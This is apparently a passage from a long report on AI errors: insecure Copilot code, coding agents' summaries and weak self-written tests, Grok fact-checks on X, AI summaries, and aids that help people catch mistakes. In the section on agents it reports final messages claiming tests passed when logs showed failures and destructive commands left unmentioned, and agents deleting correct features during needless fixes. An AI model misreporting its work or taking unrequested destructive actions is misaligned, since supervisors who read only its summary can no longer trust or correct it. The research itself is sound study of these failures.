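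In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) asked 44 professional developers to do two Java tasks. One task was to open an encrypted connection to a server, and the other was to let a desktop program read a Gmail inbox with the owner's permission. Each developer did one task with GitHub Copilot, running the older model GPT-4o, and the other without AI. The researchers told the developers that the code would be assessed for security as well as for whether it worked.

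Copilot helped developers get their code to work. On the Gmail task, 20 of 22 developers with Copilot succeeded, compared with 10 of 22 without it. But nobody in either group wrote a fully secure solution. In the connection task, for example, none of the programs checked that the certificate belonged to the intended server, so an impostor with a valid certificate for another site could have intercepted the data. All of these programs connected successfully, so a developer who judged the code by running it would have been satisfied.

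Few developers realised that their code was insecure. They acknowledged it after 8 of the 44 tasks done without Copilot and 3 of the 44 done with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Earlier experiments with Codex, an older OpenAI model, had mixed results on how much harm AI does. According to Mousavi and colleagues, Perry and colleagues found that people with AI wrote less secure code and were more likely to overestimate its security, while Sandoval and colleagues found at most a 10% increase in critical security bugs. Developers clearly overrate the security of their code, but it is less clear that AI makes them overrate it more.

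Only two of the 44 deliberately asked the assistant about security, and one of them got sensible recommendations but finished without acting on them. Most of the 14 developers studied in *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) said they didn't fully trust AI with security-sensitive code, yet none of the 14 mentioned security in their first prompts, and only two caught problems that nobody had pointed out.

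Some of these developers could have gotten safer code by asking Copilot for it, but they didn't ask because the program already worked. When Mousavi and colleagues reopened 38 of the chats and told Copilot to improve the code's security, it corrected 13 of 14 uses of outdated or unspecified encryption standards and 42% of the missing server checks, though it fixed little in the Gmail task.

### Agents that report on their own work

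Coding agents take a request, edit the files, run commands and then summarise what they did. The person supervising them may read only the summary. According to Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), 37% of respondents used AI agents at work every day in April 2026, up from 14% in 2025.

*AgentLens* (2026) describes reviews of agents' work in which some final reports claimed that tests or other automatic checks had passed when the logs showed failures. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) compared agents' final messages with their command logs and counted three faults together: claiming that tests passed without running any, running a destructive command without mentioning it, and editing files while reporting almost nothing. Google's Gemini CLI did one of these in 5 of 18 runs and Anthropic's Claude Code in 2 of 18. Most of the 14 configurations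 tested never did.

Recent agents seem to rarely invent test results. In the experiment behind *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI ran the tests before their final message in all 288 checkable steps. The more common problem is that agents truthfully report that the tests passed, but the tests were too weak to find the mistake.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, by the Amazon researchers Cuadron and Gupta (2026), measures how much damage this does. They made 280 chains of 20 requests from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects, with later work in each chain building on earlier work. Each chain involves about 8,200 lines of changes. Agents running ten models worked through the chains without feedback, while hidden tests written by the projects' own developers graded every step.

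On sound code, the agents completed about 95% of individual requests. If each request had an independent 5% chance of failure, an agent would complete all 20 in 36% of attempts. In practice, the agent completed every request and broke nothing that had worked before in 39% of attempts, on average. The whole project worked at the end in 51% of attempts, because later work sometimes repaired an earlier mistake.

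Agents generally submitted their work once their own tests passed, but those tests barely lowered the chance of a mistake. When the submitted code was faulty, the next request started from it and failed about twice as often. Some of that difference is because hard requests tend to follow other hard requests, but the same requests failed 9 to 19 percentage points less often when they started from the original developers' code.

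Developers who skim an agent's summary because another agent has approved the work gain little protection. When asked whether finished code was correct, the ten models were right 53% of the time. Seven accepted at least 77% of the faulty code, and the other three rejected between 41% and 58% of the correct code.

### What automatic tests miss

Tests are a poor safeguard when the same model writes both the code and the tests. If a model invents `SESSION_TIMEOUT_MINUTES`, it may also write this test:

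```python
assert settings.SESSION_TIMEOUT_MINUTES == 15
```

The test passes because the settings file contains that line. It checks that the invented setting has the value 15 but doesn't check whether anyone gets logged out. A useful test would log in, move the clock forward 16 minutes and try to open a record.

Code that calls an invented function can still pass its tests. Developers often replace an outside service, such as a payment company, with a stand-in so that tests don't charge real cards. The stand-in in Python's standard library accepts a call to any function name unless the developer restricts it. A call to an invented refund function would pass the test, then crash the first time a customer asked for a refund.

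In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, 58.1% of respondents used AI to write or improve tests, according to Ardan Labs' *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026). *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) compared pull requests (proposed changes to a project) and found that agents' new tests resembled human developers' tests and covered the new code about equally well. But agents were less likely to update or delete existing tests, so a project may keep tests for behaviour that has since changed.

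Agents also often change code without changing any tests. Moran (2026), in *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, studied 4,882 pull requests by five agents and found that only 49.6% of those that changed code also changed tests. Where agents did both, the test changes increased how much of the changed code ran during testing in 35.9% of the Java cases and 22.5% of the Python ones. In some of the other cases, existing tests may already have covered the changed code. A test can also run a line without checking its result, as the timeout example shows.

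Tests can also miss security flaws, because most check that a program does what it should for an honest user. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) cites BaxBench, a set of tasks in which models write server-side code for web applications. Roughly half of the programs that worked correctly were still open to attack.

Software is therefore only a partial exception. Running the code exposes most invented packages and functions with almost no effort, and there is no equally easy check for a court filing or news article. When code runs but does the wrong thing, a test helps only if whoever wrote it knew from some source other than the code what the program should do. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, the hidden tests found mistakes that the agents' own tests had missed, because the projects' developers had written the hidden tests for their own purposes. This favours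 the interface view, since easy and informative checks do catch errors, but somebody still has to supply the expected answer.

### People who cannot read the code

A school nurse who can't read code can now ask an agent to build a website where parents enter their children's allergies. She has to judge the website by using it. Anthropic found that people check facts slightly less often when Claude produces a finished document or program. That may matter less here, because trying the program is a real check.

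Cuadron and Gupta's results suggest how much such a check can achieve. When they told agents only that a request had failed, and let them try one repair after each failure, the share of completed chains rose from 51% to 59%. For the two models they tested, naming the failing tests once helped as much as about three rounds of saying only that the request had failed. The nurse can't name a failing test, but she can report that the second child's allergies disappeared when she saved the form.

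However, that experiment involved no actual users. Its hidden tests detected every failure they covered, while a person would notice only failures in what she happened to try, so 59% is probably closer to the best she could hope for from complaints that vague.

Vague requests can also do harm. In *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), agents working alone were asked to review and fix changes that were already correct. Every model edited the code in at least 64% of its runs, and Claude Fable 5.1 removed the new feature in 5 of 25. When the agents could use an automatic rule checker that reported nothing to fix, they left the code alone every time. Cuadron and Gupta found that false alarms did much less harm. After correct work was wrongly rejected, about 98% of the needless repairs left it still passing the tests. Those tests might not catch every unwanted change, though, and a nurse who asks an agent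 to "check everything again" may not notice that a rarely used page is gone.

She could discover the missing logout without reading any code if she thought to leave the site open for 20 minutes and then try to view a record. She is less likely to find out whether one parent can open another family's record, because the site would look normal to her and to every parent who used it as intended.

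## How fabrications spread through social media and conversation

A social media post doesn't have to pass any check before strangers read it, unlike code, which has to run, or a court filing, which an opponent can challenge. AI text can reach readers when someone posts a chatbot's answer, when a chatbot replies publicly in a discussion, or when a search engine or online shop shows an AI summary to people who never asked for one. Researchers know more about how this text affects what people believe than about how far its errors spread.

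### Posting a chatbot's answer

Knowing that an AI wrote something doesn't seem to protect readers from it. Spearing, Gile and colleagues ran two experiments with 1,223 people (*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, 2025). In the first, they had ChatGPT write a one-sided case for trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and high earners benefit everyone. Some participants saw ChatGPT named as the author, and others saw "Alex Kennedy". A control group read about a retiring radio host.

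People who read the economics article agreed with its claims more than the control group did, and the byline made no significant difference. A passage explaining why AI can be biased or wrong reduced people's general trust in AI but didn't significantly reduce the article's influence. ChatGPT's standard disclaimer had no detectable effect. In the second experiment, correcting the article's claims reduced its influence, but only the passage and the correction together removed it completely.

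The researchers asked ChatGPT for a biased article on a contested question, so the result concerns persuasion as much as fabrication. Blanchard and colleagues list sharing intentions among the study's outcomes, but the first experiment measured reasoning and trust, not willingness to share.

*Beliefs and Sharing Intentions of Human- and AI-Generated Fake News* measured how willing people in 27 European countries were to share eight short headlines about the war in Ukraine, half of them false and half written by AI. People were less willing to share the false ones, and it made little difference whether a person or an AI had written them. But participants also rated each headline's accuracy, which may have made them more careful than they are when scrolling. Saying one would share a headline is also easier than sharing it in front of friends.

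The wrong AI answers people post are hard to count because pasted AI text looks like any other text. Spearing and colleagues cite a study in which people were only 59% accurate at detecting AI-generated misinformation about the same war and tended to assume a person had written it.

### Asking Grok whether a post is true

On X, anyone can tag the chatbot Grok under a post and ask "is this true?", and Grok replies in the thread. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) counted about 1.7 million English-language requests for Grok or Perplexity's bot to check posts between February and September 2025, or 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots. A September 2026 revision lowered the count to 1,555,275.

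The revised version of *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) also compares Grok with three professional fact-checkers on 188 posts. Grok agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. These similar rates suggest that many of the posts were hard to classify, so Grok wasn't necessarily wrong when it disagreed with a fact-checker. The earlier version, based on 100 posts, had shown a wider gap, with 54.5% agreement for Grok and 64.0% among the fact-checkers.

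Many disagreements are also matters of degree. Renault and colleagues found that Grok and Perplexity gave the same rating 52.6% of the time on posts that both had rated. In 13.6% of cases, or about one in seven, one bot called a post true and the other called it false. In the remaining third, they differed less sharply.

Models check facts better when given good evidence. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test in which 15 models tried to predict which of six ratings the fact-checking site PolitiFact had given to each of more than 6,000 claims. Grok usually doesn't show users clear evidence for its answers. In a sample of requests from January and February 2026, Wack and Warren found that 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or included a link, 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 9.8% gave no evidence.

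People question true posts as well as false ones. Of the posts that Grok judged either true or false, it called 51.4% true. If those verdicts are mostly right, Grok corrects people who doubt accurate posts about as often as people who believe false ones. In a sample of Grok's verdicts, Perplexity's model agreed with 84.2% of the "true" ones and 79.8% of the "false" ones, excluding those it couldn't resolve. But two models that draw on the same web pages may make the same mistakes. Some of the doubt also wasn't sincere, since an AI model classified about a quarter of the requests as rhetorical or as containing no question.

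In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that AI fact-checks shifted the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional ones do in other studies. When participants knew that the verdict came from Grok, their reactions split along party lines, which didn't happen with Perplexity. A persuasive wrong verdict can presumably mislead people in the same way. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, had already found that an older model's fact-checks could make people worse at telling true headlines from false ones, even though the model identified most of them accurately.

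A bot's errors can also be less independent than those of human fact-checkers, because one change to its instructions affects its replies everywhere. In an AFP report published by Dawn (2025), Angie Holan, director of the International Fact-Checking Network, complained that Grok had mishandled very sensitive questions after being instructed to give pre-authorised answers. When the AI expert David Caswell asked Grok who might have changed its instructions, it named Elon Musk, X's owner, as the "most likely" culprit. This guess appeared in a news report, although Grok probably had no evidence for it beyond what anyone could read online.

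### How far the replies travel

Few people see most of Grok's replies. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, collected 169,137 exchanges from the bot's first three months in X's threads. The median reply received 44 views and no likes, replies or reposts. This limits the damage from a wrong answer, but also means a correct one does little for people who have already seen a false post. Some replies reach many more people, and these figures don't count views of replies shared as screenshots.

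Bobek and colleagues didn't compare the view counts of false posts with those of the replies correcting them, so the size of the gap is unknown. The timing suggests it is large. Grok usually answered within three minutes, but requests for verification typically came about six hours after the post appeared. Many people could have read and reposted it by then.

Volunteers on X write and rate Community Notes. A note appears under a post for everyone once contributors who usually disagree rate it helpful, but the median wait for a helpful note was 21 hours among the posts in Bobek and colleagues' sample. Most posts never get one. Wack and Warren found displayed notes under only 3.3% of the 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok about. X's rules also prevent it from displaying notes that confirm a post is accurate, although volunteers had written 2,981 such notes on the posts in the sample.

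Grok may be drawing effort away from this slower system. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou that uses data from the three months before Grok's launch to estimate what would have happened without it. The numbers of note requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell below that estimate in the following three months. Three months is a short period from which to project a trend, and Indicator's reporting had found that the programme was declining slowly. If the effect is real, some posts now get a correction from Grok that a few dozen people see instead of a note that every reader would have seen.

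### Summaries nobody asked for

Someone who tags Grok on a post has at least noticed that the post might be wrong, but people who see an AI summary at the top of a search page may have been looking for a train time or a film review, not trying to check a claim.

DW describes a 2025 test in which the BBC asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity about current news, using BBC articles as sources. BBC journalists judged that 51% of the answers had significant problems, and 13% of the quotations from BBC articles were altered or absent from the article cited. In October 2025 the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union published a larger test, in which 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers. They found significant problems in 45% of the answers, including serious sourcing problems in 31% and major inaccuracies in 20%.

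The 20% figure is the closest to a fabrication rate, though it includes outdated facts. A missing or misleading source is a fault, but the statement itself may be true. Broadcasters also have an interest in showing that AI companies mishandle their work. The assistants have improved since, so neither test measures the error rate of today's models. The tests also didn't cover the summaries that appear above ordinary search results.

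A newer test by Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, shows that publishing a correction doesn't always fix chatbots' answers. Full Fact asked chatbots about false claims before and after publishing articles that debunked them. On a claim about AI-made images of Earth, Grok and one Gemini model later gave correct answers based on those articles, but two other Gemini models kept giving wrong ones. Links can also give false reassurance, as when one chatbot supported a false story with links to the sort of fake news articles that Full Fact often debunks.

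Few readers open the links in AI summaries, so hardly anyone can be comparing a summary with its sources. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When a Google results page had an AI summary, they clicked a source inside it on 1% of visits and an ordinary search result on 8%. On pages without a summary, they clicked an ordinary result on 15% of visits. The summary may not have caused the whole difference, because searches that produce one may be easier to answer in a few lines.

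### A misleading figure about misleading summaries

The best-known result on AI summaries and shopping comes from UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* In the experiment, 70 people read reviews of products such as headsets and radios, or chatbot summaries of those reviews. They said they would buy the product in 84% of cases after reading a summary and 52% after reading an original review. The article describes customers as 32% more likely to buy after reading a summary, but the difference is 32 percentage points, or about 60% in relative terms.

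The effect doesn't apply to summaries in general. Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) report in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* that models changed the tone of what they summarised 26.42% of the time. The researchers told a reviewer that they used summaries that had wrongly turned neutral or negative reviews positive, because the purchasing test required clear changes in tone.

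An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, shows how rare such summaries were. Each of four models summarised 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics:

| Model | Neutral or negative review became positive | Positive review became neutral or negative |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 4.0% | 7.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.7% | 7.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.9% | 6.7% |
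| Phi-3-mini | 3.8% | 23.0% |

If 4% of summaries raise purchases by 32 points and the rest have no effect, the average rise is about 1.3 points. But the models made positive reviews less positive more often than the reverse, so the overall effect could be fewer purchases. Some of the apparent changes may also be labelling mistakes, because the model that classified the tone of each text matched customers' star ratings 92% of the time in a separate check. That 8% error rate is about as large as most of the figures in the table.

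Live Science misreported a second number from the paper. Its article *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* says that AI "hallucinated 60% of the time when queried about the products", but the 60% came from a different test, in which models had to judge news items from after their training. UC San Diego's announcement had made clear that the questions were about news. Live Science could have made this mistake without using AI, and a reader would have had to open another page to find it.

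Better evidence comes from Amazon itself, although it concerns fake reviews rather than statements that a model invents. *AI Summaries Overrepresent Fake Reviews* reports that after Amazon introduced AI summaries, products with low grades for review credibility rose by an average of 20% in the sales rankings. Products sold by Amazon, which are much less open to manipulation, fell by about 10%. The proposed explanation is that the summaries rely on extracting keywords, and the wording of fake reviews gives those reviews disproportionate influence. Shoppers who might have distrusted a gushing review then read the same claim in Amazon's neutrally worded summary.

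### How a claim loses its source

People can remember a fact but forget where they learned it. Psychologists call the resulting mix-ups source confusion. A fabrication becomes more dangerous when someone remembers it as coming from a more reliable source.

*When Hallucinations Travel* reports two preregistered studies of how fabrications spread, meaning the researchers committed to a plan in advance. Participants made a choice about medication after reading standard information and an AI reply containing fabrications of varying severity. In the first study, with 295 people, stronger fabrications changed how people understood a risk and how they weighed a drug's speed against how long it lasts. They also made people more confused about which information came from which source, especially when the AI had invented a causal mechanism.

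An invented explanation may be easy to absorb because it connects true facts. Suppose someone reads in a leaflet that one painkiller works more slowly than another and causes less nausea, and a chatbot adds that slow absorption protects the stomach. That explanation isn't in the leaflet, but it makes both facts easier to remember. If asked why they chose the slower drug, the person will probably repeat the explanation, and may later recall it as part of the leaflet.

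In the second study, 242 people talked through their decisions. Those who received stronger fabrications used more of the AI's false content in their reasons, evaluated it less critically and relied less on the original information. When they later recalled the interaction, they were worse at reasoning about where the information came from. Stronger fabrications had a more limited effect on what people passed on afterwards.

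These findings suggest that much of the harm happens while people are making up their minds, before they tell anyone else. Later corrections could therefore be less effective, because someone who thinks a claim came from the leaflet won't apply a warning about the chatbot to it. The limited retelling is reassuring, but study participants have less reason to discuss a drug than patients who are about to take it.

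Outside a laboratory, retelling can make a claim seem to come from a more credible source than it did. Suppose a school nurse reads in a search summary that tablets delay sleep by 40 minutes, and tells a parent that she has read about it. The parent then posts that the school nurse recommends banning tablets after dinner. Nobody has lied, but other parents now judge the claim by what they think of the nurse, even though it came from the search summary.

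### Repetition and rare large audiences

If people seldom repeat what a chatbot tells them, most people who believe a fabrication got it directly from an AI. Suppose 100 people believe a chatbot's false answer, one in ten repeats it, and each of those convinces three others. The first 100 would convince 30 more people, who would convince another 9, and so on, for a total of about 143 believers. Seventy percent of them would have got the claim from the chatbot, so better answers would prevent more false beliefs than persuading people to be careful about what they repeat.

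The result changes if a few people have large audiences. Even with only one believer in ten repeating the claim, it would still keep spreading if each repetition convinced more than ten people on average. Nobody has measured how many believers repeat an AI fabrication or how many people each repetition convinces. The experiments measure what people believe or say they would share, and the data from X cover how many people see a bot's replies, but neither tracks a false answer from the original chat to the people who came to believe it.

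Evidence that fabrications spread widely therefore comes mainly from single incidents. In October 2025 someone proposed a Community Note falsely claiming that an MSNBC video of a large protest in Boston was from 2017. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) reports that X never approved the note, but screenshots of it spread, and Senator Ted Cruz based a post on them that he later deleted. The screenshots looked official, and viewers could easily miss that the note was only a draft.

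Whether a person or one of X's AI note-writers wrote the note, the incident shows that a false statement can get past a safeguard that has worked as intended, but not how often that happens. Cases like this become known because a senator, a newspaper or a court was involved, while a parent who repeats a chatbot's mistake in a group chat leaves no public record.

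## Which warnings, sources and other aids help people catch errors

A fabrication is easiest to stop before the first person to read the chatbot's answer repeats it. Developers and researchers have tried to help that reader spot errors with aids ranging from a line of small print to a 20-hour course.

Some of these aids improve people's judgement, while others mainly make people more suspicious. Several well-known results look different when we also count the right answers that people reject.

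### General warnings

Users can read a warning such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info" without acting on it. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) tested that warning on 186 fourth-year medical students. The students chose between two diagnoses for each of three cases, then read feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, in favor of the other diagnosis. They changed their minds 15.3% of the time without the warning and 15.9% with it.

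The title overstates the evidence. The researchers wrote every case to fit both diagnoses, so ChatGPT's advice contained no clear errors for the warning to help students catch. The students also ignored most of the advice, so a warning could do little to reduce their reliance on it. The estimate is imprecise too, since the data are compatible with the warning either halving the odds of changing a diagnosis or more than doubling them.

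Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) ran a better test in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, because half of the advice they showed people was right and half was wrong. They asked 400 people to answer logic questions from the US law school admission test and to estimate quantities, such as the number of chickpeas in a picture. People first answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and could change their answer. Some saw plain advice, while others saw the same advice with a reminder to verify it, with uncertain words highlighted, or with the answer implied but not stated.

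These are the results for the logic questions, excluding cases where a person already agreed with the advice. The last column shows *d′*, which measures how well people tell right advice from wrong advice, calculated from the group figures.

| Version of the advice | Followed wrong advice | Followed right advice | Sensitivity (*d′*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 56% | 66% | 0.3 |
| With a reminder to verify | 44% | 71% | 0.7 |
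| Uncertain words highlighted | 38% | 52% | 0.4 |
| Answer implied, not stated | 37% | 58% | 0.5 |

The reminder was the least effective aid at stopping people from following wrong advice, but the only one that didn't also discourage them from following right advice. It was also the only aid that significantly improved the balance between rejecting wrong advice and following right advice, though with a *p*-value of 0.04 among many comparisons, this could be due to chance. On the estimation questions, none of the aids significantly improved this balance.

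One possible reason is that a warning helps only people who have some way to act on it. A logic question contains everything needed to answer it, so a doubtful reader can think again. Doubting an estimate of several hundred chickpeas doesn't help a reader make a better one, and Bo and colleagues had asked participants not to consult other sources. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but the earlier results on warnings fit it reasonably well. A warning helped people in the 2024 experiment with the neon green sun judge claims they often knew something about, but ChatGPT's standard disclaimer had no detectable effect on readers of Spearing and colleagues' one-sided economics article.

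### Notes on where a system tends to fail

A more specific warning tells people which answers to distrust. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested this idea before most people had used a chatbot. Their 225 participants each classified 30 items, either judging whether hotel reviews were genuine, identifying landscapes in satellite images or naming birds. Some worked alone, and others had suggestions from a simulated AI, which the researchers described as 90% accurate.

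The AI was 95% accurate on 20 of the items and much worse on the other 10, which came from two difficult groups, such as a pair of similar woodpeckers. Some participants saw a note beside each of those 10 items, for example that the AI was only 20% accurate on that type.

People who had both the AI and the notes were more accurate overall than people without AI on two of the three tasks, but that comparison combines the benefit of the notes with the benefit of the AI. Compared with people who had only the AI, they did significantly better on just one of the six difficult groups, the woodpeckers. People without AI also did better on woodpeckers than people who had only the AI, so the notes mostly undid harm that the AI had caused. Blanchard and colleagues describe the experiment more favourably, as showing better checking and more appropriate reliance across all three tasks. The experiment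 had about 25 people in each group, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

The notes did not make people trust the AI less. If anything, participants relied on it more for items without a note. This was sensible when the AI was right about 95% of those items, but it would be risky if the developer had overlooked a weakness, because users could take a missing note to mean that the AI was reliable on that item.

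A school nurse might see a comparable note that the assistant often invents references. Blanchard and colleagues found no study that compared how closely people scrutinize different kinds of content, so it is unknown whether the note would make her look up a reference.

### Highlighting doubtful passages

Highlighting can lead people to doubt a single word or number. In the second experiment of *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025), 120 people used an AI search tool to decide which of two cars had more cargo space relative to its length. They made three comparisons, and on the third the tool's first answer was often wrong.

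In that comparison, only 26% of people who saw plain text chose the right car. When the tool marked figures in red if the model had given them a probability of 50% or less, 53% chose correctly. When it also marked higher-probability figures in green, 58% chose correctly.

The search records show that highlighting prompted more checking where it was needed. Among people who asked for the whole third comparison at once, 15 of the 31 with highlighting asked a useful follow-up question, compared with only two of the 19 without it. On the previous comparison, where the answer was right, only 5 of the 24 people with highlighting who asked this way followed up. Accuracy on the two easy comparisons stayed high.

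However, the set-up favoured highlighting. Spatharioti and colleagues had given the model correct measurements for everything except the first question in the third comparison. Its errors therefore came with low confidence, and anyone who asked again could get the right figures. An ordinary chatbot may be confident about a wrong figure, or repeat it. The tool also ran on GPT-3, already an old model, because its successor didn't provide the probabilities.

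Highlighting did less well in Bo and colleagues' test. On the logic questions, people followed both wrong and right advice less often, so most of the change was general distrust. Highlighting was also the only aid that significantly lowered people's ratings of how accurate and helpful the advice was and how confident it made them.

The difference may lie in what the colours marked. A low probability for a car's cargo volume suggests that the number may be wrong, whereas a low probability for a word in an argument may only mean that several other words would have worked as well.

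### Explanations and links

An explanation takes longer to read than a highlighted figure, and users have to leave the page to follow a link. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* compared explanations and links in an experiment with 308 people. Each person answered eight factual questions with help from an AI application called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Its answers came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. The linked pages were real and mostly accurate.

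The last column below estimates how often people would be right if the AI were right 90% of the time and they responded to its answers in the same way.

| What came with the answer | Agreed when AI was wrong | Agreed when AI was right | Estimated accuracy with a 90% accurate AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78% | 67% | 63% |
| Explanation | 83% | 78% | 72% |
| Links | 68% | 73% | 69% |
| Explanation and links | 77% | 80% | 74% |

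Kim and colleagues picked questions that fewer than half of people could answer, so the wrong answers tended to sound more plausible. As a result, people with no support agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones.

Links improved people's judgement, reducing agreement with wrong answers by 10 percentage points and raising agreement with right ones by 6. Explanations mainly made people more likely to agree with an answer, whether it was right or wrong. Agreement rose more for right answers, so explanations were of some use, but they also led people to accept more errors.

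Which aid looks best therefore depends on how often the AI is wrong and how much its errors matter. People accept the fewest wrong answers when they are given links alone. But if the AI were right 90% of the time, they would end up with more right answers from an explanation alone than from links alone, because they would reject fewer correct ones. The explanation might suit someone looking up film trivia, but a nurse checking a dose should prefer the links.

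Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link, while 45 opened one every time they could. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't open them. Those who opened a link and still answered incorrectly may have skimmed the page, or opened the one link of three that didn't settle the question.

In an earlier, smaller study by Kim and colleagues, one participant gave ChatGPT a puzzle about doubling grains of rice on each square of a Go board. ChatGPT got the size of the board wrong. The participant accepted its answer at first, then checked sources, noticed the mistake and corrected it. A linked source gave a specific fact that the participant could compare with the answer.

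Links can also give people unwarranted confidence. When a wrong answer came without an explanation, adding links raised people's confidence in their own answers from 4.9 to 5.4 out of 7. Some participants wrote that links made an answer more credible just by being there. Irrelevant links might have some of the same effect.

### Search results and passages from the source

Showing the evidence next to the answer saves the user a click. In *Catch Me if You Search* (2025), Nahar, Lee and colleagues repeated the method of the 2024 warning experiment with 560 people and newer models. One group saw only the answers, another also saw the top three Google results beside each answer, and a third had to run a search themselves. Everyone rated each answer's accuracy from 1 to 5.

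| | Genuine answer | Minor fabrication | Major fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 4.0 | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| Search results beside it | 4.0 | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| Own search | 4.2 | 3.4 | 2.6 |

Search results lowered the ratings of fabrications without changing those of genuine answers, a sign of better judgement. People who searched for themselves also rated genuine answers higher. Nahar and colleagues suspect that people discount evidence in an AI's favour when the AI supplies it. Even so, the average rating for a minor fabrication remained above the middle of the scale.

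About nine in ten searches turned up at least one correct answer, partly because the questions concerned popular misconceptions, which many websites debunk. A search for an obscure reference is less likely to be conclusive. The researchers also required people in the third group to search, so the experiment doesn't show how many would have done so on their own. Both groups with search results rated the AI lower overall (3.3 out of 5, against 3.6), which gives companies a reason to avoid showing search results even though they help people catch errors.

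A study from the Australian research agency CSIRO (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of evidence for checking an AI's work. In March 2026, the researchers asked 162 people to check details that an AI had extracted from three articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. On average, 30% of the details were wrong. One group could consult the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and the third saw an AI-written explanation of whether the detail was right.

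Overall accuracy was 85.7% with the full text, 83.1% with the paragraphs and 80.8% with the explanation, and the differences could be due to chance. But people accepted 71.5%, 64.7% and 86.5% of the answers respectively, and these figures reveal very different mistakes. Let *a* be the share of right answers that people accepted and *b* the share of wrong ones. Then

0.7*a* + 0.3*b* = acceptance and 0.7*a* + 0.3(1 − *b*) = accuracy.

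Solving for each group gives approximate rates:

| Support | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected | Time per correct judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 74% | 9% | 46 seconds |
| Three paragraphs | 81% | 16% | 33 seconds |
| AI explanation | 40% | 2% | 25 seconds |

People given the explanation missed more than half of the errors, but they also rejected hardly any right answers. On these averages, *d′*, which measures how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, is 2.0 for the full text, 1.9 for the paragraphs and 1.8 for the explanation. The explanation therefore made people much more willing to accept an answer but barely affected their ability to tell right from wrong.

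That difference matters a lot when errors are rare. Suppose an AI extracts 1,000 details, of which 50 are wrong, and people behave as they did in the experiment. People shown explanations would miss about 30 errors and reject about 18 right answers. People shown paragraphs would miss 10 errors but reject about 150 right answers, which somebody would have to recheck. Explanations might be the better choice for a list of hobby clubs, but they wouldn't be for a medical review.

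All three groups were about equally accurate on short facts such as a location, but on summaries and lists, people did better with the full text than with the explanation. This is probably because three paragraphs or a short explanation can leave out the sentence needed to check the answer. Irons and colleagues made this comparison only after planning the main analysis, so the result needs repeating.

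### A second AI as checker

Irons and colleagues told the people reading explanations that a different AI would check each answer, but the same model wrote the right answers, the wrong answers and the explanations. The researchers asked it to justify each answer, although it sometimes objected instead. The results therefore show how people respond when they believe a second AI has checked something, not how good an independent AI checker would be.

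A real checker could save people a lot of work. Suppose it reviews the same 1,000 answers and flags 80% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones. A person would then have about 88 answers to check, 40 of them wrong. But the other 10 errors would now appear to have passed a check. The checker would miss more errors if it tended to make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the answers, as Churilov's five models did when they invented the same package names.

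In Yazan and colleagues' browsing study, people who chose to consult a second AI were more accurate overall. This may be because of the kind of people they were, so the evidence that consulting a second AI helps is inconclusive.

Asking the checker to explain the case for and against a claim may help. Irons and colleagues cite research in which such explanations reduced overreliance but didn't eliminate it.

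### Making people pause or answer first

Some designs, called cognitive forcing functions, make users stop and think. In the best-known test, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), 199 people looked at pictures of meals, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and picked a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation at once, while others faced an obstacle, such as having to wait for the suggestion or give their own answer before seeing it.

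When the AI was wrong, the obstacles cut the share of people who chose the AI's ingredient from 64% to 48% and raised the share who chose the right one from 8% to 27%. People without AI got 49% right on the same questions, so the obstacles reversed less than half of the drop in accuracy.

Average accuracy across all the questions rose only from 56% to 57%. Since people did much better on the quarter of questions where the AI was wrong, they must have done slightly worse on the rest, falling from about 72% to 67%. At those rates, an obstacle raises the average score only if the AI is wrong more than about 21% of the time. With an AI that was wrong once in 20 answers, it would lower the score by almost 4 points. These figures are rough because they rest on small differences between averages. An obstacle might still be worth using where a wrong answer does much more harm than a missed right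 one.

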